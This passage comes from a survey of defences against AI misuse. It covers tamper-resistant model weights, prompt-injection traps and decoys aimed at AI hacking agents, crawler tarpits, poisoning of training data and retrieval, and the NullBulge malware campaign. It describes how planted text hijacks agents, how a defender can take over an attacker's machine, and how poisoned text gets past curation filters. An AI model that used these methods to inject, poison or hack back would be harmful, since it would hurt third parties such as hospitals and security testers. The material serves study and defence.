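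That is a stronger claim than the results support. On new questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, and with three runs of each it is hard to know whether the difference is real. The test also covered only about 3% of the original study's 10,000 steps. The paper's own discussion is more cautious, describing the result as a limit on what filtering can guarantee, not on its usefulness.

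Attackers would also still need to obtain data on whatever the model doesn't know, because changing the form of the weights doesn't supply missing facts. The attackers in both studies already had suitable training material. Filtering therefore remains a reasonable way to release a model that lacks particular knowledge. But a developer can't treat the 10,000-step result as a minimum, because those attackers didn't change the form of the weights before training.

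### What honest users lose

Protecting a model lowers its ordinary performance for everyone who uses it, whether or not anyone attacks it. Estimates of the loss depend heavily on who measured it.

| Defence | Measured by | General test | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Tamirisa and colleagues | MMLU, without the blocked subjects | 67.9% | 57.3% |
| TAR | Kuo and colleagues | MMLU | 68.0% | 47.4% |
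| TAR | Hossain and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | about 45% | about 18% |
| SEAM | Wang and colleagues | MMLU | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| SEAM | Kuo and colleagues | MMLU | 68.0% | 63.0% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a variant of it. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the tests and models differ, and Kuo and colleagues trained their own protected versions. Still, for each defence, the smallest reported loss came from its designers. Few people would choose a model that had lost 20 points when they could download an unprotected one of the same size for free. Kuo and colleagues also found that protected models refused more harmless requests, though the refusal rate was below 3% for the largest models they tested.

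O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of performance in unrelated subjects after filtering. They tested harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those overlapped with the material they wanted to remove. That makes sense for measuring side effects, but virologists and geneticists are the lawful users most likely to need the material the filter removed. The excluded topics include viral vectors, which medical researchers use to deliver gene therapies.

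#### Fine-tuning for lawful work

Lawful fine-tuning may also trigger the damage in self-destructing weights, because SEAM's effect depends on the direction of a training step, whatever the user's purpose. A bank that wants realistic scam messages for staff training, for instance, might fine-tune on much the same text as a scammer. In the two-weight example, an honest user whose data had a gradient of (3, 0) would take a step of (−0.03, 0). That step would raise the ordinary error by 0.12, half as much as the misuser's step did.

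The available results are fairly reassuring about common tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model and an unprotected one to judge the sentiment of short texts, sort news stories, solve maths problems and follow general instructions. The SEAM model was 1.5 points worse at maths, 3.3 points better at following instructions and about equal on the rest. They also fine-tuned the SEAM model on 2,000 requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. Its average general score rose slightly, and the share of safe requests it refused fell from 16% to 8%.

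Fine-tuning on a dataset that was one-fifth harmful did not set off the trap either. The model kept its general ability, and its harmfulness score stayed below 10%. None of these tests covers the bank's case, because its data would be mostly or entirely of the kind that is meant to trigger SEAM.

A user whose model collapsed completely would notice and could download it again, losing some time and computing power. Partial damage is worse because the user may blame their own data or use the weakened model without realising it is damaged. A clear warning with the download would help, whether or not the developer is legally liable for the trap.

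Tamper resistance can also benefit honest users. Hossain and colleagues confirmed that harmless fine-tuning makes ordinary models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a company that adapts a chatbot to its products may weaken the safeguards by accident. CRL, one of the defences they tested, reduced average harmfulness after such fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it barely helped against deliberate attacks.

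### What would count as a fair test

The protocol in *TamperBench* is a good starting point because it gives the attacker many attempts and requires the resulting model to be capable. The second condition is especially important for self-destructing weights, because a test that measured only compliance would wrongly count the defense as a failure when a model complies with every harmful request but writes nonsense.

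A fair test would also include attacks that the designer didn't train against and attacks that don't rely on fine-tuning. Given the dispute over *Deep Ignorance*, the attacker should be able to prepare the weights first, both for the protected model and for the unprotected model used as a comparison. People outside the design team should choose the attacks. The results should state the attacker's total effort and expense, including data and failed attempts, since the number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard the work was.

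Researchers running the same test should pay equal attention to honest users. They would fine-tune protected and unprotected models on a range of lawful tasks, including some that use nearly the same material as the blocked tasks, with the same number of attempts for each model. They should report the worst results as well as the average, because the average alone could hide a few users whose models were ruined.

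Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, but this doesn't show how a defence would perform at that scale. All the experiments used language models, so they provide no direct evidence about the image generators used to make sexual deepfakes.

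## Experiments on traps for hostile AI agents

Traps on a company's own server can affect anyone who breaks in, whereas traps in released weights affect only people who download them. Since 2024, researchers have built server traps specifically for AI agents. The early ones defeated almost every agent in their designers' tests. In a 2026 retest, fixed traps of this kind made no difference to current agents, but decoys that respond to the agent's actions still worked well.

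### How prompt injection can help a defender

An attacking agent works in a loop. Its language model generates a command, software runs it against the target, and the model uses the reply to generate the next command. The person running the agent might supply only the target's address.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the material, which the model then follows as if its owner had written them. This is normally a danger to people who use agents, but an agent that breaks into a network has to read what the network sends back, so the network's owner controls part of its input.

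A defender can use this control to stall the agent with endless useless work. A more aggressive defender can get the agent to run a command that lets the defender take over the attacker's machine. This is a form of hacking back, even though the attacker's own software lets the defender in.

### The first experiments

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested both approaches with a system called Mantis. Mantis runs decoy services that look easy to break into, and it injects text into a decoy's reply only after an agent has broken in. A person looking at the reply would not see the text.

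The researchers tested Mantis on three practice machines that a training site rated "very easy" to break into. They attacked these with three publicly available agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in six to ten out of ten runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs. Depending on how it was set, Mantis either stalled the agent or took over its machine, and it did so in about 95% of runs.

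The test used easy machines, which made it more difficult for Mantis because an agent could find the real weakness before a decoy distracted it. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without a defence.

Striking was slightly more reliable than stalling because the agent had to obey only briefly. But striking achieves little if the attacker keeps the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Stalling still works in a sandbox, and it can cost the attacker money because the model has to process every long, useless reply.

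In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky relied mainly on false information, and only one of their 15 techniques needed prompt injection. They tested most of the techniques on three agents and four models, using 4,233 pieces of doctored material such as files, web pages and system messages. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68%, depending on the model. However, they counted a false statement as a success once it entered the agent's notes, whether or not the attack then failed.

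The researchers also had one agent, running on GPT-4o, attack 11 practice machines three times with traps and three times without. It never got into a machine with traps, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate. But the agent also failed to get into four of the 11 without traps, so only the other seven provide evidence that the traps worked.

All three agents could be led to run untrusted code on the attacker's machine without prompt injection. Adding prompt injection to the other techniques usually made them less effective, because the models detected the manipulation and refused to continue. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues concluded that prompt injection might not be a reliable defence in the long run.

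#### Agents that expect traps

The same study tested the traps against adaptive adversaries. Warning the agent about the traps in its instructions cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would leave it little to work with. A combination of several detectors let 14.19% of traps succeed but rejected only 25% of harmless material.

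The researchers argue that even 14.19% favours the defender, because an agent may meet many traps. If each trap works with probability p, and the traps work independently, the chance that at least one of n traps works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For ten traps, this is 1 − 0.8581¹⁰, or about 78%. The true figure could be much lower, because the calculation assumes the traps are independent, and an agent that recognises one trap will probably recognise others like it.

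### Tests on current agents

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried the same kinds of traps on newer models in *AgentSnare*. They set 13 fixed traps at once around 15 web applications with known weaknesses. The attacking agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 or GLM-5.3, which gave 60 pairings of model and application, and it had three attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings both with and without the traps, and the total for each model was also unchanged.

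As tested, the traps did not prevent any attacks from succeeding, and the agents' records help explain why. The agents ignored six of the traps, including the prompt injections and the instructions to run code, because these had nothing to do with what they were trying at the time. They gave up on five others after one or two checks. The researchers were comparing the traps with their own system, so they had little incentive to tune them well, but better tuning would have had to make a large difference for the traps to be effective.

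Wang and colleagues' system, AgentSnare, uses a small language model to extend a fake computer as the agent explores it, so that each clue leads to something consistent with the last. No agent broke into a real application in any of the 60 pairings, compared with 13 and 19 successes against two existing decoy systems. The agents directed about half of their actions at the decoy. An agent designed to spot decoys broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, and none when AgentSnare protected them.

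Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used decoys to identify an attacker and then sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. With this defence, Claude Opus 4.8 broke into five of 40 applications, down from 26. A second attacker, the open-source program ARTEX, broke into none, down from 20, although nine of the defended applications had no valid run. On 20 applications not used in designing the defence, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

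The defence tested by Roh and colleagues uses decoys to identify an attacker, then sends it to a copy of the application. ARTEX carried out a working attack on the copy in about half of its runs against the defence. The method doesn't require the agent to obey planted text or even to believe it. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs and Opus did so in none of 80, yet both did far less damage to the real applications. Roh and colleagues did not compare their method with blocking an attacker once the decoys had identified it, so sending the attacker to a copy may add little protection.

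A small experiment suggests that bait adds less protection than ordinary repairs. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had an agent with a 4-billion-parameter model attack a mock service that leaked a real access key. The agent stole the protected records in all 20 trials. Fixing the leak reduced the thefts to zero, so also planting a fake key could not reduce them further. The fake key did let the service identify the agent and cut it off in 19 of 20 trials, which is useful for tracing an attack.

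#### The future of prompt injection as a defence

Two of Mantis's three creators have since moved away from prompt injection. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly train models and build agents to resist it. Their new traps instead try to identify the attacker's model by requiring an agent to supply revealing text before it can get something it is seeking. The traps picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. The paper also says that striking the attacker's machine is not generally applicable, because it can count as hacking back.

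*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, found that a capable automated attacker could still reliably get current models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public tests. A defender could in principle use the same methods, but would usually face an unknown agent and have few chances to adapt before it left or succeeded.

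Traps that deceive AI agents without injecting instructions seem likely to remain effective longer than traps that inject them. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, examines 10,962 decisions by 21 models and compares the models with 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people.

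### Counting AI agents on decoy servers

These traps matter more if many intruders are AI agents. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts. They identified eight potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts.

That ratio is hard to interpret. A simple program can make thousands of attempts, so AI agents may have been a larger share of the attackers than of the attempts. The researchers also detected agents partly by whether they responded to prompt injection, so they may have missed agents that ignored the injected prompts.

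The count is also two years old, and attackers' tools have since changed. Roh and colleagues cite reports from Google and Microsoft that criminals and spies were using ARTEX by late August 2026, within weeks of its release, and sometimes gained privileged access within hours. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October after this abuse. *Say Shibboleth* describes another campaign, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model and agent software from files left exposed by mistake. These reports show that AI agents carry out real intrusions, but not how often.

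### When the agent runs on a hospital's computer

Suppose an attacker has hijacked a computer in a hospital's radiology department and runs an agent from it. The agent breaks into a decoy at a software company and follows planted instructions that give the company control of the hospital's computer.

Mantis makes this connection automatically, before anyone has checked who owns the machine. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine or use it to enter the attacker's network. In this case the defender might collect patient records or seize a machine that radiologists need for scans, and the network would be the hospital's. The hospital would have to investigate two intrusions, the attacker's and the defender's. The attacker would lose one compromised computer and might have many others.

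The Mantis experiments could not reveal this kind of harm, because the researchers ran the attacking agents on their own isolated machines. By their measure, the hospital case would count as a success, since the attack failed and the defender gained control of the machine. Sandboxing could make the problem worse, because careful attackers can isolate the machines they own, while a hospital has no reason to prepare its computers for an agent it doesn't know about. Strikes may therefore be most likely to succeed against careless attackers and to harm innocent third parties.

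The best argument for striking is that disabling the hospital's hijacked computer might protect its next target. But the company can protect itself by blocking the agent or diverting it to a decoy, and it can warn the hospital or the hospital's internet provider. If the company strikes instead, the hospital bears most of the risk without having agreed to it. I think this case is a strong reason not to automate strikes, whatever the law allows.

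Stalling is much safer for the hospital, but it may keep the agent running on the hospital's computer for longer, using up processing power that staff need. If the attacker pays for the model with a stolen account, the account's owner will get a larger bill.

### Authorised testers and search tools

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and report what they find. Mantis treats breaking into a decoy as evidence of malicious intent, but a tester's agent may do that as part of the job. If Mantis struck back, the client would gain control of the tester's computer, which could hold confidential findings about other clients.

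In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) used text from a web server to hijack an AI security-testing tool. The attack could have given the server's owner access to the tester's system. They then added several layers of protection to the tool.

False information can also hurt the client who planted it. If a planted claim that a server is fully up to date misleads a security tester's agent, the agent may report no problems, and the client may leave a real weakness unrepaired. The client can avoid this by warning the tester or removing the traps during the test.

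A search tool that only reads public pages should rarely trigger Mantis, which activates only after a break-in. Traps in ordinary web pages are less selective. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried to place theirs where human users would neither notice them nor be confused by them, but a search tool may read text that its user never sees. It might then repeat a false statement to the user or abandon the task.

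Bait can catch a legitimate program even when the program has no reason to touch it. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent used the planted access key even though it already had the correct one, and the service cut it off. In another, a legitimate agent saw the bait and ignored it. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block used in these trials.

Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms with a harmless program that followed links, and the defence never diverted it in 117 runs. But unlike real users, the program didn't log in, search or upload files. Anyone the defence did divert by mistake would stay on the fake copy until an operator stepped in.

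## Field measurements of tarpits and poisoning services

A trap laid on a public web page for AI companies' crawlers may also catch a search engine, an archive or a student's research project, because anyone can visit the page. Website owners have used such traps since early 2025, and researchers have begun to measure where the traps' output goes. One page of it has reached a released training dataset, but no published measurement shows that any of the output has made a model worse.

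### Four tools and what their makers want

Nepenthes is a tarpit that a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B., released in January 2025. It serves slow-loading pages whose links lead only to more such pages. It can fill these pages with babble from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word according to which words tend to follow the previous ones. Short phrases look natural, but the text as a whole makes no sense. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* quotes two suggested uses from the tool's website. A site owner can hide real pages among so many fake ones that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or can waste the AI company's computing power. The website also warns that the code is deliberately malicious.

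Iocaine came out the same month and is named after a fictional poison. It sits in front of a website and returns generated pages to unwanted crawlers. Its developer, Gergely Nagy, described being on "a crusade" to make life miserable for the people who run crawlers on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). The tool's documentation is milder, saying that the program started as a garbage generator but is now meant to reduce the load that crawlers put on a server without burdening ordinary visitors much.

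Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes the most restrained version, a feature that any customer can switch on. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions, it adds hidden links that lead to a series of AI-written pages. The pages are irrelevant to the site but based on real scientific facts, because the company did not want to spread misinformation. The links also help Cloudflare identify crawlers, since hardly any person would follow four of them in a row. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a blocked crawler's operator notices and changes methods.

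The poisoning service Poison Fountain appeared around the start of 2026. Site owners pass crawlers' requests to it, and it replies with newly generated text and code containing deliberate errors. The anonymous people behind it say they work for major US AI companies. One of them, quoted by Futurism, called the service a weapon and argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

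Of the four, only Poison Fountain needs to damage a model to achieve its purpose. A tarpit can succeed even if the AI company later throws away every page, because the crawler has already spent time fetching them.

### What people on Reddit describe

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest study of these tools so far. It draws on 931,640 Reddit posts made between November 2022 and June 2026 in 21 communities devoted to the conflict over AI and four general AI communities. A keyword search picked out 23,913 posts, and a language model identified the 3,312 actions in them.

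An "action" here is a post, which may propose a tactic, announce a tool, ask how to use one or discuss one in detail. Data poisoning accounts for only 151 posts (4.6%) and tarpits for 64 (about 2%). The keyword search found nearly all posts about tarpits and image perturbation but missed most actions that involved no named tool, so the percentages could be different in a complete count.

Even the community built around Poison Fountain depends heavily on one person. The service's developer wrote 54% of the posts there whose author is known and 23% of the comments, and released 11 new versions between February and June 2026. About 40% of the threads included a claim that the service works, and 16% included some scepticism. Across all the communities, the researchers found 43 threads with testable claims about text and code tools. In 11 of these, people claimed that the tools' output would get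 through AI companies' filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

### How much of the output gets through filters

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand for false facts, broken logic, and functions that didn't exist or that the code used wrongly. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples, but could find no error in the remaining third or so. One code sample was valid but did the opposite of what it should in two cases. A fluent sports report mentioned a baseball team that doesn't exist, the Fort Worth Astros.

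They then ran the output through four public curation pipelines. StarCoder2, the pipeline for code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from public repositories. Of the surviving code that the researchers had checked by hand, 65.2% was defective, nearly the same proportion as before filtering.

StarCoder2's training data comes from public code repositories, while Poison Fountain sends its code to crawlers through websites. The 93.6% result therefore applies only if someone also puts the code in repositories. At least one other tool does this, but the study didn't measure how much poisoned code the repositories contain.

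The results for text varied far more. The table shows how much of each kind of material survived three pipelines that researchers have used to build public training datasets.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
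| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in the FineWeb dataset | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's 0.1% is weak evidence that it filters out poison, because it also discarded nearly all the genuine text. Two pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of unfiltered web pages, mainly because most of those pages were not in English and the pipelines discard non-English text. Real technical documentation is a fairer comparison, since most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. C4 kept about the same share of each, and FineWeb kept a larger share of the poison than of the real documentation. None of the three pipelines removed text because it was wrong.

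Zhang and colleagues also tested material from three published poisoning attacks, all of which had changed models' behaviour in earlier experiments. The pipelines passed the poisoned versions at rates within about six percentage points of those for the clean originals. Public filters mostly check how a document looks, so a well-written falsehood can pass them.

Checking the content is harder. Human checkers agreed with one another almost perfectly, but six language models given the same criteria agreed with the humans only weakly to moderately. A company could also run suspicious code to see whether it works, or look up factual claims, but this would cost more.

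AI companies have a much easier defence against tools whose developers advertise them. The researchers found all the working traps in their main count through public posts, and an AI company can read the same posts and exclude those addresses. Poison on sites whose owners keep quiet about it would be harder to avoid.

### From a trap to a training dataset

Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Zhang and colleagues identified eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated content, and checked what the archive had stored from each in the first half of 2026. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a homemade tarpit on a blogger's site, and 14 from Poison Fountain.

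The tools' own developers ran all three addresses. The other five supplied nothing, for reasons ranging from blocking crawlers to serving only ordinary blog pages. The archive had never recorded one of them, an independent copy of Poison Fountain. The count therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an ordinary site owner installs one of these tools.

The main total of archived documents is also incomplete. Two sites run by Iocaine's developer accounted for another 4,353, almost eight times as many, but the researchers left them out because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites. The total would also miss tarpit pages on other sites that nobody discusses on Reddit.

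Not every archived page ends up in a training dataset, so the researchers also searched FineWeb. It covers crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only the Nepenthes maze could have contributed. Two of the crawls had captured 36 pages of the maze. The researchers found one of those pages among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from the two crawls. The page contains babble such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and its timestamp matches the archived copy's to the second. One page in 36 is close to the 3% of archived maze pages that the researchers' own version of the FineWeb pipeline kept.

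That page proves that the route exists, but it is far too little text to affect a model. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are also far too few. The 250-document backdoor result doesn't apply to them because they contain assorted mistakes with no shared trigger.

The researchers trained no models on this material, so the study does not show how much of it would damage a model. They also had no access to AI companies' private filters, which may be much stricter than the public ones or may have the same blind spot. Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they collect. The amount of Poison Fountain's output in any commercial model's training data could be zero or many times what Common Crawl holds.

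Researchers could get a first estimate of the damage by training two small models on the same code, with a known amount of Poison Fountain's output mixed into the training data for one of them. The experiment would cost little compared with training a commercial model, and it would show whether the main claim of the service's supporters is plausible.

#### What a tarpit costs a crawler

Zhang and colleagues measured one effect of a tarpit directly by running a crawler against their own copy of Iocaine and against an ordinary site with pages of similar size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it found more than four new addresses per request on average, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

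Only a limit set by the crawler's operator would end such a visit. But a cap on pages per site is easy to set, and a company that crawls millions of sites has good reason to have one anyway. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, someone who claimed to run an AI company said that tarpits like Nepenthes are easy to avoid. Aaron B. disagreed in the interview with 404 Media, citing several million lines of access logs, and said that even Google's crawler had been caught. The logs are evidence that crawlers entered the maze, but they don't record whether the crawlers' owners noticed the expense.

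### Comments planted on other people's sites

A poisoner can reach more of the web by writing on pages that belong to somebody else. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

- 0.034 is the share of pages with a comment section, from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl.
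- 0.719 is the share of comments that remain after software extracts the text from a page.
- 0.055 is the share of the resulting documents that a public curation pipeline keeps.

The result is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training dataset. But the comparison assumes that someone plants a comment on every page in the archive that allows it. To get 250 poisoned documents into training at this rate, a poisoner would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

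The team simulated all of this to avoid harming anyone, putting its text into saved copies of pages and posting comments only on its own test sites. On the live web, spam filters and moderators would stop some comments, so the true rate may be lower. The estimate also depends on a single pipeline. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which in the team's tests removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

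Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Graf's team trained models. They added text to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favourable sentence than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised that rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training to follow instructions, most of the effect disappeared, and the poisoned model scored 54.0% compared with 51.3% for the clean one.

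The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after the same training, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for backdoors in AI agents, where larger models were more vulnerable. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a backdoor, but these experiments don't test that explanation. Users of finished chatbots would probably notice little from such a campaign.

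The burden on site owners is more certain. Unlike a tarpit, which runs on its owner's server, planted comments are spam on other people's sites, where someone has to find and delete them.

### False pages that chatbots look up

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a false page on a personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a made-up championship, and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact, according to the excerpt in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026).

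Despite that title, the case almost certainly had nothing to do with training. Companies take months to train and release a model, so no new model could have learned about the contest overnight. But many chatbots can search the web when a user asks a question and add what they find to the text they are working from, a process called retrieval. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* compares the stunt to search-engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that search engines rank them highly.

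Someone who poisons retrieval doesn't have to get past a curation pipeline or wait for the next model. The false page works as soon as a search returns it, most easily on a subject nobody else has written about, and stops working as soon as searches return something better. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader of the blog reported that the chatbot Grok was already describing the hot dog article as deliberately fake.

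Poisoning can fail even on an obscure subject. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, published a rival page claiming the title, but the chatbot still named Germain. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that the BBC's article and several blog posts had given the original claim more weight, even though the BBC's article said it was untrue.

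Activists have used the same weakness. In June 2026, AI-written answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the AI mixing up its sources and partly to a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the group had 46,000 followers in August. The answers summarised search results, so this too looks like poisoned retrieval.

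A campaign like this leaves the model unchanged, so it achieves nothing lasting for people who want to damage AI systems, as Poison Fountain's makers do. It may still embarrass a company and make people trust AI answers less, but it does so by misinforming whoever happens to search.

### Who else is affected

The people who read the rabies story were users of a search engine that had been promoting itself as an alternative to AI-filled results. They had not scraped anyone's work. The hot dog story probably harmed nobody, and the rabies claim was easy to check. Germain found that companies had used the same method on more serious subjects, getting AI tools to repeat self-promotional financial advice and a fake study of a medical product. Those cases were commercial, but an activist's false post on a medical subject would reach patients in the same way.

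Poisoned training data could do damage that is slower and harder to trace. A programmer who asks a model for help might get code that runs but does the wrong thing, as many of Poison Fountain's samples do. No one has documented such a case, and the programmer would have trouble telling it from a model's ordinary mistakes.

#### Smaller developers

The confirmed contamination is in resources that anyone can use. Among open datasets, FineWeb and DCLM come entirely from Common Crawl, as do 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. A university group or small company that relies on these datasets gets whatever the public filters missed. A large AI company can run its own crawlers, license material from publishers and pay people to improve its filters.

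Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as scientists generally want them to, give poisoners more to study. People who train models in languages with little text online are also exposed, because a given amount of poisoned text makes up a larger share of their training data. The researchers present both as concerns for future work and did not measure either.

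TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes a similar argument about systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often use narrower datasets and fewer checks, but it gives no example of such a system being poisoned. A hospital that trains only on its own records would not train on poisoned web pages, though it might start from an open-weight model whose developer had.

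Poisoning is therefore a poor way to target the companies its supporters most object to. The same amount of poisoned data probably harms a small open project more than a leading commercial one, and could widen the gap between them.

#### Search engines and archives

Nepenthes doesn't distinguish AI companies' crawlers from others. Its author warns that a site that installs it will probably disappear from Google's results, as heise online's *Nepenthes* reports. That would mainly harm the site, whose owner accepted the risk, but it would also harm people who would have found the site's real pages through a search.

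In a June 2026 story filed under *scraping* on Techdirt, Tori Noble lists others who depend on crawling. Journalists and researchers use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old versions of websites. An archive that stores a maze wastes space, and a historian may later have to work out which pages were real. Invented scholarship could cause similar confusion. Slides from a July 2026 meeting of the IRTF (2026), an internet research body, describe a journal of fictional academic articles as an attempt to poison both training data and search results.

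Depending on how the owner sets them up, these tools can catch crawlers that respect a site's wishes, though defenders often say they catch only those that don't. Sites normally use a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should avoid. Zhang and colleagues found that the Nepenthes developer's own file left the maze open to crawlers, and that Poison Fountain returned generated content even when a crawler requested robots.txt. A crawler that obeyed all the instructions on those two sites could still have collected their output.

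Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth shows that a trap can be more selective. Cloudflare hides the links to its decoy pages from human visitors, tells search engines not to index the pages, and doesn't show them to crawlers it has verified. A crawler run by a new archive or a lone researcher may not be verified, but if it reaches the pages, it collects irrelevant facts instead of false ones.

### The operators' replies

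Site owners who use these tools reply that they first tried asking crawlers to stay away. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and 404 Media reports that some AI companies ignore it or find ways around it. Others, it reports, keep changing the names of their crawlers, so owners can't keep their lists of blocked crawlers up to date. OpenAI's crawler requested pages from one site more than 3 million times in a day. Anthropic's requested pages from iFixit, a repair company, more than a million times in a day. In March 2025, Cloudflare counted over 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers across its network, just under 1% of all requests.

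Even Noble, who defends crawling, accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and that some owners can't afford to upgrade. The complaint about ignored opt-outs is therefore serious, and it supports a stronger response than adding another line to an opt-out file.

It is less clear that a tarpit reduces the burden. OSnews warns that Nepenthes gives crawlers what they look for, so they keep coming back and keep the owner's processor busy. Iocaine's developer evidently takes this problem seriously, since the tool's stated aim is now to lower the load. Whether it succeeds depends on how much computation a fake page takes compared with a real one, and on how many extra requests the maze attracts. An owner could compare a month with the tarpit to a month of simple blocking, but no such comparison appears to be public.

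Some supporters hope instead that tarpits will act as a deterrent, which the United Nations University (UNU) lists among their possible strengths. Aaron B.'s pages received millions of visits from crawlers after they went online, which suggests that a public warning did not keep crawlers away, at least from that site. This evidence is weak because the maze is designed to keep generating visits once a crawler has entered.

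Server costs can justify wasting a crawler's time but not feeding it falsehoods, because true but irrelevant text keeps it just as busy and does much less harm if it spreads elsewhere. Poison Fountain's makers give a different justification, their fear of machine intelligence. Even someone who shares that fear needs a reason to think the poison slows anything, and 14 archived documents don't provide one.

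## Case reports of sabotage and of court-ordered takedowns

Poisoned web pages can harm a model only if a company trains on them. A few people have acted more directly by hiding malicious code or instructions in software that others install on their computers. Most of the people this put at risk had not misused AI. Microsoft instead asked a court for permission to seize a website from a group that sold stolen access to AI services, though it is hard to tell how much misuse the seizure prevented.

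### NullBulge and the Disney breach

In spring 2024, someone using the name NullBulge began spreading malicious software among people who make pictures with AI. NullBulge claimed to be "protecting artists around the world", according to *NullBulge*, a report by the security company SentinelOne. The services it advertised included "payback through honeypots and malicious mods".

One of the lures was an add-on for ComfyUI, which 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* describes as a very popular graphical interface for Stable Diffusion. The add-on came with doctored copies of OpenAI and Anthropic software, and these copies collected the passwords saved in a user's browser and sent them to NullBulge. NullBulge also put fake AI tools on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and spread booby-trapped add-ons for the driving game BeamNG. Some victims then got ransomware,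 which encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

NullBulge said it had taken over the account of the add-on's original author. SentinelOne doubted this because the add-on had never contained any harmless code. The company thought the author and NullBulge were probably the same but couldn't confirm it.

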